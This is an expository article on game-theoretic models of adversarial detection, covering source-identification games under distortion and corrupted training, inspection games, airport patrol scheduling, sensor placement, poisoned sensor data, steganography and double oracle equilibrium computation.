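Let X be a fair coin, let Y produce ones with probability 0.8, and set λ to 0.029. For long sequences, the defender accepts anything with between 40% and 60% ones. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can disguise a sequence with up to 70% ones by bringing it down to 60%. Most sequences from Y have about 80% ones, so the attack succeeds only when Y produces 70% or fewer. The exponent for misses is D(0.7, 0.8), or about 0.041 bits per symbol, where each distribution is written as its share of ones.

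| Budget | Most ones the attacker can disguise | Exponent for misses | Extra symbols that halve the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 60% | 0.151 | 7 |
| **0.10** | 70% | 0.041 | 25 |
| **0.15** | 75% | 0.011 | 94 |
| **0.20** | 80% | 0 | – |

At a budget of 0.2, the attacker can disguise a typical sequence drawn from Y, and longer sequences stop helping the defender. At budgets slightly above 0.2, the attack almost always succeeds.

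Barni and Tondi call the set of sources that the defender can't reliably tell from X the indistinguishability region. It contains every distribution the attacker can move into the accepted range. In the example, it runs from 30% to 70% ones at a budget of 0.1 and from 20% to 80% at a budget of 0.2. The exponent for misses is the smallest divergence of any distribution in the region from P_Y, so it is zero if Y lies in the region.

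### The security margin

The region depends on λ as well as the budget. With a lower λ, false positives fall more slowly, but the defender can accept a narrower range of sequences and catch more attacks. With a budget of 0.25, for instance, the attacker can reduce the share of ones from 80% to 55%. The defender can still reliably tell the two sources apart by accepting only sequences whose share of ones is closer to 50% than that, which requires a λ below about 0.007.

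As λ approaches zero, the accepted range shrinks to the single value 50%, and the attacker needs a budget of 0.3 to reach it. *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) calls this limit the security margin of the two sources. The defender can choose a λ that makes both kinds of error fall exponentially if the attacker's budget is below the margin, but not if the budget reaches it. In the coin example, the random attack shows that the defender can't raise the margin by also studying the order of the symbols.

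For two-symbol sources, the margin is the difference between their probabilities of a one. In general it equals the earth mover distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both are piles of earth and the work is the amount moved times the cost per unit. Suppose pixels have brightness 0, 1 or 2, and the cost is the change in brightness:

| Brightness | Source X | Source Y |
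|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **1** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **2** | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The attacker can darken every pixel of brightness 1 to 0, then darken three-fifths of those that began at brightness 2 to 1. Each step darkens 0.3 of all pixels by one level, so the earth mover distance is 0.6. Darkening 0.3 of all pixels directly from brightness 2 to 0 gives the same distance but changes each of those pixels by two levels.

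The direct route is worse if the budget limits the largest change to any one pixel. Barni and Tondi consider this limit more suitable for images because a few large changes may be visible. They prove that the same procedure solves both problems for costs of this kind. It matches the darkest pixels of one source with the darkest of the other, then moves on to brighter pixels. Under the limit on single changes, the margin in this example is one brightness level.

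If both sources are normally distributed and the budget limits the mean squared change, the margin is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, if genuine images have a mean brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the forger's have a mean of 103 with a standard deviation of 14, the margin is 9 + 16 = 25. An alteration with a typical size of 5 brightness levels is then enough to make the distributions match.

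Random noise does much less damage than an attacker who makes the same number of changes. Flipping 30% of Y's symbols at random lowers the share of ones only from 80% to 62%, because some zeros become ones. A detector that works at a given noise level may therefore fail against an attacker who can change the same number of symbols.

### Learning the ordinary source from examples

Real defenders rarely know P_X. They have a training sequence from X, and in the basic version of Barni and Tondi's extension the attacker has the same one. The defender must meet the false positive limit for every possible P_X. The best rule pools the test and training sequences and measures how far each departs from the pooled frequencies:

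h(P, T) = D(P, U) + c · D(T, U)

Here P, T and U are the empirical distributions of the test sequence, the training sequence and the two combined, and c is the length of the training sequence divided by that of the test sequence. The defender accepts if h is below λ, again with a correction that vanishes for long sequences.

Suppose half the training symbols are ones and the two sequences have the same length. A test sequence with 64% ones gives a pool with 57% ones and an h of about 0.029. The defender therefore accepts any test sequence with 36% to 64% ones, and an attacker needs a budget of 0.16 instead of 0.2. If the training sequence is ten times as long as the test sequence, the upper limit falls to about 60.5%, close to the 60% that applies when P_X is known. If the training sequence is far shorter than the test sequence, the defender accepts everything.

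The wider range helps the attacker at any fixed λ but doesn't change the security margin. The measure h, like the divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the accepted range still shrinks to a point as λ approaches zero. An attacker with a separate training sequence can't work out the defender's rule exactly. Barni and Tondi show that the indistinguishability region is still the same if both training sequences grow in proportion to the test sequence. Attacks from sources outside the region may succeed less often.

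The attacker gains much more by tampering with the training data. In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, Barni and Tondi (2017) consider an attacker who supplies a share α of the training symbols. The defender knows α but not which symbols are fake.

Suppose 900 genuine training symbols contain 450 ones, and the attacker adds 100 fake ones. The defender sees 550 ones in 1,000 symbols. Any 100 of the symbols could be fake, so the defender can't rule out that the attacker added 100 zeros, which would make the genuine share of ones 550/900, or 61%. To keep false positives within the limit, the defender must accept test sequences with that share, so the attacker only has to bring Y's 80% down to 61%.

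Replacing genuine symbols is more effective. If the attacker turns 100 zeros into ones in a training sequence of 1,000 with 500 ones, the defender sees 600 ones. These could also have come from a source with 70% ones after an attacker replaced 100 ones with zeros, so the defender must accept 70%. The security margin of the two coins falls as the attacker supplies more of the training data:

| Share of fake training symbols | Margin if the attacker adds them | Margin if they replace genuine ones |
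|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **10%** | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| **15%** | 0.12 | 0 |
| **23.1%** | 0 | 0 |

When the margin reaches zero, the attacker can send sequences from Y without altering them. Barni and Tondi call the share at which this happens the blinding corruption level. It never exceeds one half, so an attacker who supplies half the training data can make any two sources indistinguishable. (For replacement with two-symbol sources, they print a level of a quarter of the difference between the sources' probabilities of a one. Their general formula gives half the difference, as in the table.)

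### Attackers who also alter ordinary sequences

An attacker who wants to discredit a detector might also alter sequences from X, so that the defender rejects them. Changing 15% of the symbols in each source's sequences brings both coins to 65% ones, which makes them indistinguishable. This takes a budget of 0.15, half of what an attacker who alters only Y's sequences needs.

Pan, Li and Tan (2022) report in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* that Tondi, Barni and Merhav studied this kind of attacker for sequences of fixed length. In that setting, the attacker has a dominant strategy that doesn't depend on the sources.

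Pan and colleagues study a defender who can keep collecting symbols until the evidence is strong enough. The attacker changes each symbol independently, with fixed probabilities that may differ between the sources, and can shift each source's distribution by only a limited amount. The defender must keep the chance of error below a chosen level under any attack, and wants to decide as quickly as possible.

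In equilibrium, the defender keeps observing until the frequencies are far enough from anything the attacker could have produced with all but one of the sources, and then chooses the remaining source. For example, if the attacker can shift the coins' probabilities by 0.1, the defender chooses X once the share of ones is clearly outside the range from 70% to 90%. The attacker, also in equilibrium, moves each source as close as possible to what the others could become. In the example, X then produces 60% ones and the other coin 70%.

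As the permitted error probability approaches zero, the number of symbols the detector needs approaches the logarithm of the inverse of that probability, divided by the divergence between the altered sources. For an error probability of one in a million, the formula gives about 62 symbols from X or 72 from Y without an attack, and about 610 from X or 640 from Y with one. The actual numbers would be higher because the stopping rule includes corrections that the formula ignores.

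Pan and colleagues also consider an attacker who doesn't know which source is active and has to treat all of them alike. They show that the defender can do better against this attacker, but they don't find the equilibrium. In the coin example the defender gains nothing, because an attacker who turns 23% of ones into zeros and 43% of zeros into ones moves the fair coin to 60% ones and the other coin to 70% without knowing which is which.

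### When disguise has a price

So far, alterations within the budget have carried no penalty, so the attacker uses as much of it as helps. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019) instead let the attacker choose a distribution q from a given set. The attacker's payoff is the probability of going undetected minus a penalty c(q) that depends on this choice. The defender's loss is the probability of a miss plus a weight γ times the probability of a false alarm.

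The best test depends on which distribution the attacker uses, so the defender has no dominant rule. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that a mixed equilibrium exists but a pure one may not. In equilibrium, the defender can use a likelihood ratio test, which flags a sequence if its probability under the attacker's mixture is more than γ times its probability under ordinary behaviour.

As the sequences get longer, the attacker disguises the attack less and uses distributions ever closer to the lowest-cost one, because the defender will almost certainly detect the attack anyway. The overall error then falls at the same rate as in an ordinary test between normal behaviour and the lowest-cost attack. In one of the paper's examples, the normal source produces ones with probability 0.5, the lowest-cost attack produces them with probability 0.8, and the cost is the distance of the attacker's chosen probability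 from 0.8. The error exponent approaches about 0.08 bits per symbol.

This result requires every available attack to be far enough from normal behaviour. In another example, the attacker can choose any probability of a one from 0.6 to 0.9, with a penalty of three times the distance from 0.9. Moving to 0.7 brings a penalty of 0.6, while getting through is worth 1, so disguise can be worthwhile if the defender accepts sequences with 70% ones. In the simulations, the exponent was about 0.046 bits, whereas an undisguised attack would give 0.16.

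### Finite sequences and real images

The exponents describe how fast errors fall, but they can be a misleading guide to how large the errors are. In the coin example with a budget of 0.1, estimating from the exponent alone gives a miss rate of about 6% for 100 symbols. The actual chance that Y produces at most 70 ones is about 1%.

The defender's rule can also fail at moderate lengths. For the two coins and λ = 0.029, the correction term exceeds λ until the sequence has 644 symbols, so the defender rejects every shorter sequence. At 1,000 symbols, the rule accepts sequences with between 44.5% and 55.5% ones. It wrongly rejects about one ordinary sequence in 2,000, while the allowed rate is about one in 540 million. Accepting 40% to 60% ones would meet that limit at this length.

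The defender may also lack a dominant strategy when sequences are short. Suppose the defender sees ten coin tosses and may wrongly reject at most 1.1% of sequences from a fair coin. Nine or more heads occur 1.07% of the time, and so do nine or more tails. The defender can reject either outcome but not both, and the better choice depends on the attack. The same problem arises when dividing a false-alarm allowance between two forensic tests, and randomising may again help. In long sequences, the defender can reject both, because this at most doubles the false-positive rate and doesn't change the exponent at which it decays.

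Real images depart further from the model because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys the picture but leaves the frequency of each brightness level unchanged, so a detector that uses only these frequencies misses most of the evidence. A defender could treat pairs of neighbouring pixels as single symbols. With 256 brightness levels there are 65,536 possible pairs, but a one-megapixel image contains only 500,000 separate pairs. The correction term is then about 2.5 bits a pair, compared with 0.005 bits for single pixels, and the formula accepts nothing unless λ exceeds this larger term.

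Barni and Tondi suggest extending the theory to sources with memory, in which each symbol can depend on earlier ones. Even then, the distortion budget would be a crude measure of what a forger can do. Replacing one face with another may change few pixels but completely alter an image's meaning, while a slight brightening changes every pixel and may pass unnoticed.

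## How has the approach been used in network and physical security?

In the source-identification games, the defender could examine every symbol of a sequence. Police officers, auditors and network sensors can't check everything, so the defender has to choose where or when to look, and an attacker who can predict that choice will act elsewhere or at another time. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) review that work and later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

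### Inspection games

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, obeys the rules. In the simplest version, both choose once and at the same time. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, use these payoffs, with the inspectee's listed first:

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
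|---|---|---|
| **Cheat** | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| **Comply** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

Here g is the gain from cheating, p is the punishment, k is the cost of an inspection, and r is the inspector's reward for detecting cheating. The punishment exceeds the gain and the reward exceeds the cost, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

If the inspectee cheats with probability s, an inspection earns sr − k on average, and the inspector is indifferent at s = k/r. If the inspector checks with probability c, cheating earns g − cp on average, and the inspectee is indifferent at c = g/p. The punishment p therefore affects only how often the inspector checks. With g = 5, k = 5 and r = 10, raising the punishment from 6 to 25 cuts inspections from 83% to 20% and leaves cheating at 50%. This generalizes the result for the sleeping night guard.

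Rauhut and Junker tested these predictions on 196 people in Leipzig. The participants earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect a possible thief. Everyone played 15 rounds at each level of punishment, some starting with the low level and others with the high one. The harsher punishment reduced inspections, though by less than the theory predicts, and it also reduced theft.

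Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime only because people's strategic reasoning is limited. The inspectors' limits seem to me to matter most. Under the harsh punishment, inspectors checked more than 20% of the time, so stealing lost money on average. Under the mild one, they checked less than 83% of the time, so stealing made money. The thieves' behaviour shifted toward what was profitable at the actual inspection rates.

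The prediction also depends on who receives the fine. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the transport association keeps the fines. Suppose the fare is 2, the fine 40 and the cost of checking a passenger 1. Passengers are indifferent about paying if the association checks 2/40, or 5%, of them. The association is indifferent about checking if 1/40, or 2.5%, of passengers travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both figures. Fare evasion falls because the association earns more from each evader it catches, so checking is worthwhile at a lower rate of evasion.

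In this equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, however, a newspaper reported that Munich's fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost, even though the association was checking at roughly the rate the model recommends. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors and avoid them, and that the checks don't allow enough for differences in when and how often people travel. The model also has no mechanism that would quickly correct the shortfall, because at the recommended rate, passengers are indifferent between paying and cheating. The share who cheat will settle at 2.5% only if the association keeps adjusting its checks to what it finds.

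Avenhaus's model of arms control leaves out the cost of inspection, and there harsher sanctions do deter. A state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. If inspectors miss a violation with probability β, the state complies as long as

β < b / (b + d).

If the gain is four times the sanction, for example, the inspector must miss fewer than 20% of violations. The inspector has no reason to check less when violations become rare, because checking costs nothing.

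False alarms change this, since they make checking costly even when everybody complies. In the mixed equilibrium, the odds of a violation are

(α · h) / ((1 − β) · S),

where α is the false alarm rate, h the harm that a false alarm does to the inspector, and S what the inspector saves by detecting a violation. The sanction has dropped out again. If S is four times h and inspectors detect 80% of violations, a false alarm rate of 5% gives a violation probability of about 1.5%, and a rate of 10% gives about 3%. If the inspector can instead commit to a suitable false alarm rate in advance, the state complies.

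### A few inspections over many periods

In 1962 Melvin Dresher studied a game in which an inspector has to spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspectee sees each inspection as it happens and knows how many are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of this game.

Take three periods, one inspection, and an inspectee who wants to cheat once. Cheating gains the inspectee 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector is there, and the game is zero-sum. The solution starts from the end. If the inspector still has the inspection in the last period, the inspectee complies and both get 0. With two periods left, the same kind of indifference calculation as before shows that the inspector should inspect with probability 1/3, for an average payoff of −1/3. The inspector's payoffs in the first period are therefore:

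| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect now** | −1 | 1 |
| **Wait** | −1/3 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because an inspectee who sees the only inspection used up can safely cheat later. The inspector does best to use the inspection in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2, for an average payoff of −1/2.

With n periods and m inspections left, the probability of inspecting now is

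s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) b^(m−i), summed over i from 0 to m.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and b is the penalty divided by the gain. If detection ends the game with no further penalty, b is zero and the formula reduces to m/n. An inspector with three visits to make in twelve months would then inspect in the first month with probability 1/4. If the penalty equals the gain, the probability is 67/299, or about 22%, because the inspector does better by keeping more inspections in reserve.

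Real inspectors rarely learn what happened in a period they didn't inspect. Von Stengel proves that this doesn't hurt the inspector if the penalty is always proportional to the gain at stake. The best schedule then doesn't depend on how many times the inspectee means to cheat or has already succeeded. In the three-period example, an inspectee who can cheat twice expects to gain 3/4 instead of 1/2, but the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. Michael Maschler had earlier shown that an inspector can do better by announcing a schedule and keeping to it. In von Stengel's version, the inspector commits to the same random schedule, and the inspectee then complies as long as any inspections remain.

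### Checkpoints and patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a scheduling system called ARMOR to randomise its road checkpoints and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. The police have too few officers to staff checkpoints on all six roads into the airport all the time, a developer of ARMOR explains in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*.

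*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the program's model as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the police commit to a set of probabilities without knowing the attacker's type. The program calculates the best probabilities and draws a schedule from them.

The best probabilities for guarding different locations are seldom equal. Suppose the police can put a checkpoint on one of three roads, and it stops any attacker who meets it. An attacker who gets through gains 6 on road A, 3 on road B and 2 on road C, and the police lose the same amount.

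| Schedule | A | B | C | Attacker's best average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Equal chances** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| **Weighted** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 |

The weighted schedule makes all three roads equally attractive to an attacker. Choosing roads with equal probability is worse than always guarding road A, because it leaves the most valuable road open two-thirds of the time.

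Officers may adjust or override a schedule when local conditions make it impractical, but too many overrides would make the checkpoints predictable again. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the program warns users when their changes seem to weaken the randomisation.

Several kinds of evaluation support the claim that ARMOR improved on both equal randomisation and schedules that officers drew up by hand, and that it was worth its cost. But they can't show how many attacks it prevented. If an airport with a useless schedule would be attacked once every 50 years on average, it would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without an attack.

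Calculations within the model can compare schedules, but they take the attacker's payoffs as given. A schedule that relies on detailed estimates of those payoffs does more damage when the estimates are wrong. In the example, suppose the police have swapped the values of two roads, so that road C is really worth 6 and road A only 2. The attacker then always uses road C, which the weighted schedule never guards, and gains 6. If the police had guarded each road with equal probability, the attacker would have gained only 4.

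### Choosing what to monitor in a network

Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar applied similar ideas to computer networks in the early 2000s. In their model, an attacker chooses whether and where to attack, and an intrusion detection system chooses how to respond to reports from software sensors. They treated the sensors as a source of chance in the game because sensors can miss attacks and raise false alarms.

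In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the defender also decides where to put the sensors. The network is a graph whose edges are corridors or links. The defender may place one sensor on each edge, choosing its type and whether it processes data locally or on a shared server. A pure strategy is a plan for all the edges that stays within a budget, the server's capacity and a limit on the probability of any false alarm.

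The attacker chooses which targets to attack and one route to each. If the sensor on edge e detects an intruder with probability p_e, the chance of reaching the target undetected is the product of (1 − p_e) over the edges of the route. An intruder would therefore rather pass one sensor with a 58% detection rate than three with a 30% rate each, because the chance of getting through is 42% with the one sensor and 34% with the three.

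Lin and colleagues show with a small example that the game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the example, two separate routes lead to two different targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor.

| | Attack by route 1 | Attack by route 2 | Attack by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No sensor** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | −2, 6 |
| **Sensor on route 1** | 1, −1 | −1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Sensor on route 2** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 | 0, 2 |

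The attacker can also stay away, which gives both sides 0. If the sensor is on route 1, the attacker uses only route 2, so the defender wants to move the sensor there. If there is no sensor, the attacker uses both routes, so the defender wants to add one. In a mixed equilibrium, the defender places the sensor on each route half the time and the attacker always uses both. One attack succeeds and the other fails, so the attacker gets 2 and the defender gets 0.

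The attacker doesn't need to randomise in this game, and a harsher penalty would deter attacks. If the attacker lost 5 instead of 1 when detected, each route would give −1 on average against the same even mix, so the attacker would stay away. In the basic inspection game, the inspector would then cut inspections to save their cost. Here, the budget limits what the defender can deploy, but a sensor that finds nothing doesn't reduce the defender's payoff, so the defender has no reason to remove it.

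An attacker who can see the sensors can easily find the best route by solving a shortest-path problem in which each edge has length −log(1 − p_e), where p_e is the probability of detection on that edge. This method can fail if the defender chooses a plan at random and hides it. Suppose a route has two stages, each with a left and a right branch, and the defender is equally likely to put perfect sensors on both left branches or on both right branches. A route that stays on one side succeeds 50% of the time, and a route that switches sides never succeeds. An attacker who treated the stages as independent would give every route a 25% chance, because each branch is open half the time.

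Lin and colleagues tested this difference in simulations. They found the intruder's best routes against each plan the defender might have drawn, then checked whether any combination of those routes was also best against the random mixture of plans. This was true in only 54% of the comparisons. An intruder who doesn't know which plan was drawn often does best with a compromise route that isn't the best choice against any single plan.

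They also compared ways of choosing a single plan that the attacker will see. Adding the most useful sensor one at a time fell short of the best plan by an average of 43% of the defender's payoff range. This method easily gets stuck because, if two routes lead to the same target, a sensor on one achieves nothing until the other also has one. A method that started with too many sensors, removed some to meet the limits and then tried swaps fell short by only 3.6% on average, but by 48% in the worst case. These comparisons used invented payoffs and networks with at most eight junctions, so they don't show how well the defence would stop real intruders.

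### Falsified sensor reports and training data

An attacker may also control some of the sensors. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) models 20 sensors that observe a series of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a radio frequency is in use. Each sensor is wrong 10% of the time. A fusion centre combines their reports and tries to recover the truth.

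The attacker makes the sensors it controls flip their reports with some probability. Always flipping does the most damage while the centre can't tell which sensors are bad. But a sensor that nearly always disagrees with the others is easy to identify, and the centre can then reverse its reports and learn from them. Flipping half the time pushes the centre less towards a wrong answer, but it turns the reports into noise from which the centre can't recover any information. The centre has to assume some flipping probability to weigh the reports.

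The table shows how many errors the centre makes per 1,000 decisions with four observations per sensor and eight bad sensors, when the centre knows how many are bad. The columns give the share of reports that the attacker flips, and the rows give the share that the centre assumes the attacker flips.

| Centre assumes | Attacker flips 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
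| **50%** | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| **60%** | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| **70%** | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| **80%** | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| **90%** | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 3.0 |
| **100%** | 18.9 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 2.9 |

If the attacker always flips, the centre should assume 100%. But then the attacker would switch to flipping 50% of the time and raise the errors from 2.9 to 18.9 per 1,000. In the mixed equilibrium, the attacker chooses constant flipping with probability 0.821 and noise with probability 0.179. The centre assumes 80% with probability 0.846 and 90% with probability 0.154. Against the centre's mixture, noise causes 0.846 × 3.1 + 0.154 × 6.3, or about 3.6, errors per 1,000, as does constant flipping, so the equilibrium error probability is about 0.0036.

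The attacker's better tactic depends on the number of bad sensors. With six, the attacker always sends noise, and the error probability is 0.00038. With nine, the bad sensors are so hard to identify that the attacker always flips, and the error probability rises to 0.055. When the centre makes ten observations instead of four, it can identify bad sensors more easily, and noise becomes more attractive to the attacker.

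The centre's knowledge matters even more. If each sensor is independently bad with probability 0.4, the average number of bad sensors is again eight, but the equilibrium error probability is 0.19, more than 50 times as high. Kallas explains that the bad sensors may then outnumber the good ones, in which case no reliable decision is possible.

Attackers can also corrupt the data a detector learns from. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, consider cars that jointly train a model to recognise false safety messages. The attacker takes harmless messages, correctly labelled as harmless, and gives them extreme values typical of malicious ones. The model learns to treat those values as harmless, so it later misses malicious messages that contain them. The defence looks for training messages that don't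 fit their labels and relabels or removes them.

In the game, each side only decides whether to act. Let r_A be the probability that an attack succeeds without the defence and r_D the probability that it succeeds with it. The costs of attacking and defending are c_A and c_D. Suppose r_A = 0.6 and r_D = 0.1, so the defence prevents 0.5 of a successful attack on average. The conditions that Sagduyu and colleagues derive then give these equilibria, apart from ties at the boundaries:

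| Cost of attacking | Cost of defending | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.1** | Below 0.5 | Attack and defend |
| **Below 0.6** | Above 0.5 | Attack, don't defend |
| **Between 0.1 and 0.6** | Below 0.5 | Both sides mix |
| **Above 0.6** | Any | Neither acts |

When both sides mix, the probability of an attack is c_D / (r_A − r_D) and the probability of defence is (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D). The first formula has the same form as k/r in the inspection game, where k is the cost of checking and r is its benefit. With c_A = 0.3 and c_D = 0.1, the attacker attacks 20% of the time and the defender defends 60% of the time. Raising the cost of an attack to 0.5 cuts the defence rate to 20% and leaves the attack rate unchanged. Above a cost of 0.6, the two sides no longer mix and attacks stop.

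### Hidden messages

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph, so that nobody suspects a message is there. A common method slightly alters some of the pixels. Changes are hardest to notice in textured areas such as grass, but a detector can also work out which areas are textured and concentrate on them. Pascal Schöttle and Rainer Böhme analysed the choice of where to hide the message as a game and found an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

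Suppose a message is hidden in one of two areas of a picture, one textured and one smooth, and the detector can examine only one of them closely. If it examines the area with the message, it finds the message with probability 0.5 if that area is textured and 0.9 if it is smooth. If it examines the other area, it finds nothing.

If the sender hides the message in the textured area with probability h, the detector succeeds with probability 0.5h by looking there and 0.9(1 − h) by looking in the smooth area. The sender does best when these are equal, at h = 9/14, or about 64%. The detector also does best by looking in the textured area 64% of the time, and it then finds the message 32% of the time. It could succeed 50% of the time if the sender always used the textured area, and 45% if the sender chose between the areas by coin toss.

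A program can examine both areas, but each test adds false positives. Like an investigator of forged video, it must divide a limited allowance of false positives between tests. Moving more of the allowance to the textured area makes messages easier to find there but easier to miss in the smooth area.

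## How are equilibria found when there are too many strategies to list?

In the games about hidden messages and poisoned training data, each side had only two choices, so setting two payoffs equal was enough to find a mixed equilibrium. With more choices, an analyst doesn't know in advance which strategies the players will use, and therefore doesn't know which payoffs to set equal. Linear programming, which Kang and colleagues used for forged video, solves this problem for any finite zero-sum game.

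### Turning a payoff matrix into a linear program

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. In the two-tunings game, let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of the two tunings. The defender's program is

maximize v, subject to

- 0.9x₁ + 0.2x₂ ≥ v (method 1)
- 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ ≥ v (method 2)
- x₁ + x₂ = 1, with neither negative.

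Each of the first two conditions requires the detector to catch one method with probability at least v, so the largest possible v is the defender's best guarantee. The solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 and v = 0.55, as before. The attacker's program uses the same matrix. With y₁ and y₂ as the probabilities of the two methods, it is

minimize w, subject to

- 0.9y₁ + 0.3y₂ ≤ w (tuning 1)
- 0.2y₁ + 0.8y₂ ≤ w (tuning 2)
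- y₁ + y₂ = 1, with neither negative.

This gives y₁ = 5/12 and w = 0.55. The two programs are duals, so by a standard theorem they have the same optimum, which is another way to prove the minimax theorem.

Each additional tuning adds an unknown to the defender's program, and each additional method adds a condition. A computer can easily solve a game with a thousand of each. But there are usually far too many possible detectors and altered inputs to list, and a neural network alone has infinitely many possible settings. In *CyGym* (2025), which models the defence of a computer network, a player can act on any subset of the devices at each step. With 100 devices, a player has about 10^30 options per step.

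Nonzero-sum games are harder to solve, even when the matrix is small. In a zero-sum game, the defender can ignore the attacker's probabilities and choose the mixture with the best worst-case payoff. In a nonzero-sum game, the attacker may have no interest in causing that worst case, so the analyst has to find both mixtures together. If the analyst guesses which strategies each side uses, the indifference conditions become linear equations, but with 20 strategies a side there are about a trillion possible guesses. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes that a computer can solve zero-sum games in polynomial time, while finding an equilibrium of a nonzero-sum game is hard in general. Many detection games avoid this difficulty because they are equivalent to zero-sum games.

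### The double oracle method

Players often use only a few of their strategies in equilibrium. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, take advantage of this with a method that adds strategies only as it needs them. It requires an "oracle" for each player, meaning a procedure that finds a best response to any mixture the opponent might use. The steps are:

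1. Start with one strategy for each player.
2. Solve the small game that contains only the strategies collected so far.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, from among all the strategies in the full game.
4. Add both best responses and return to step 2. Stop when neither is an improvement.

Suppose the two-tunings game grows to four tunings and four methods, with these detection probabilities:

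| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuning 1** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Tuning 2** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Tuning 3** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Tuning 4** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Starting from tuning 1 and method 1, the method takes four rounds:

| Round | Defender's mixture | Attacker's mixture | Attacker's best response | Defender's best response |
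|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Tuning 1 | Method 1 | Method 2 (0.30) | Tuning 1 (0.90) |
| **2** | Tuning 1 | Method 2 | Method 2 (0.30) | Tuning 2 (0.80) |
| **3** | 1/2 tuning 1, 1/2 tuning 2 | 5/12 method 1, 7/12 method 2 | Method 3 (0.45) | Tuning 4 (0.60) |
| **4** | 3/8 tuning 1, 5/8 tuning 2 | 1/8 method 1, 7/8 method 3 | No improvement (0.4625) | No improvement (0.4625) |

The numbers in brackets are the detection probabilities that result from each best response. In every round, the value of the full game lies between them. In round 3, for example, the defender's mixture guarantees detection of at least 0.45, and the attacker's mixture holds it to at most 0.60. When the two bounds are equal, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the mixtures are in equilibrium. McMahan and colleagues usually stop a little earlier, once the gap is small enough.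 Tuning 3 and method 4 never enter the small game, while tuning 4 and method 2 enter it but end with zero probability.

In a finite game the method always finishes, because at worst it adds every strategy. In that case it is slower than solving the whole game at once. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* shows that the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

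McMahan and colleagues tested the double oracle method on a game in which a robot chose a path across a room and an opponent chose where to hide a sensor to detect it. A standard shortest-path algorithm served as the robot's oracle, since a mixture of sensor positions gives each spot in the room an average penalty. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, solving the full linear program took 8,713 seconds, while the double oracle method took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds. The difference was partly due to the computer running short of memory. On a smaller map with 32 placements, the times were 56.8 and 1.9 seconds.

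The same method works for some games with infinitely many strategies. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) shows that if the payoffs are continuous and the strategy sets are compact, the method ends in an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

### When the best responses are only approximate

Because shortest-path algorithms can't find the best way to evade a neural network, researchers often train a second network to act as the oracle. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat choices that earned it a high reward. The double oracle method with learned responses is called policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

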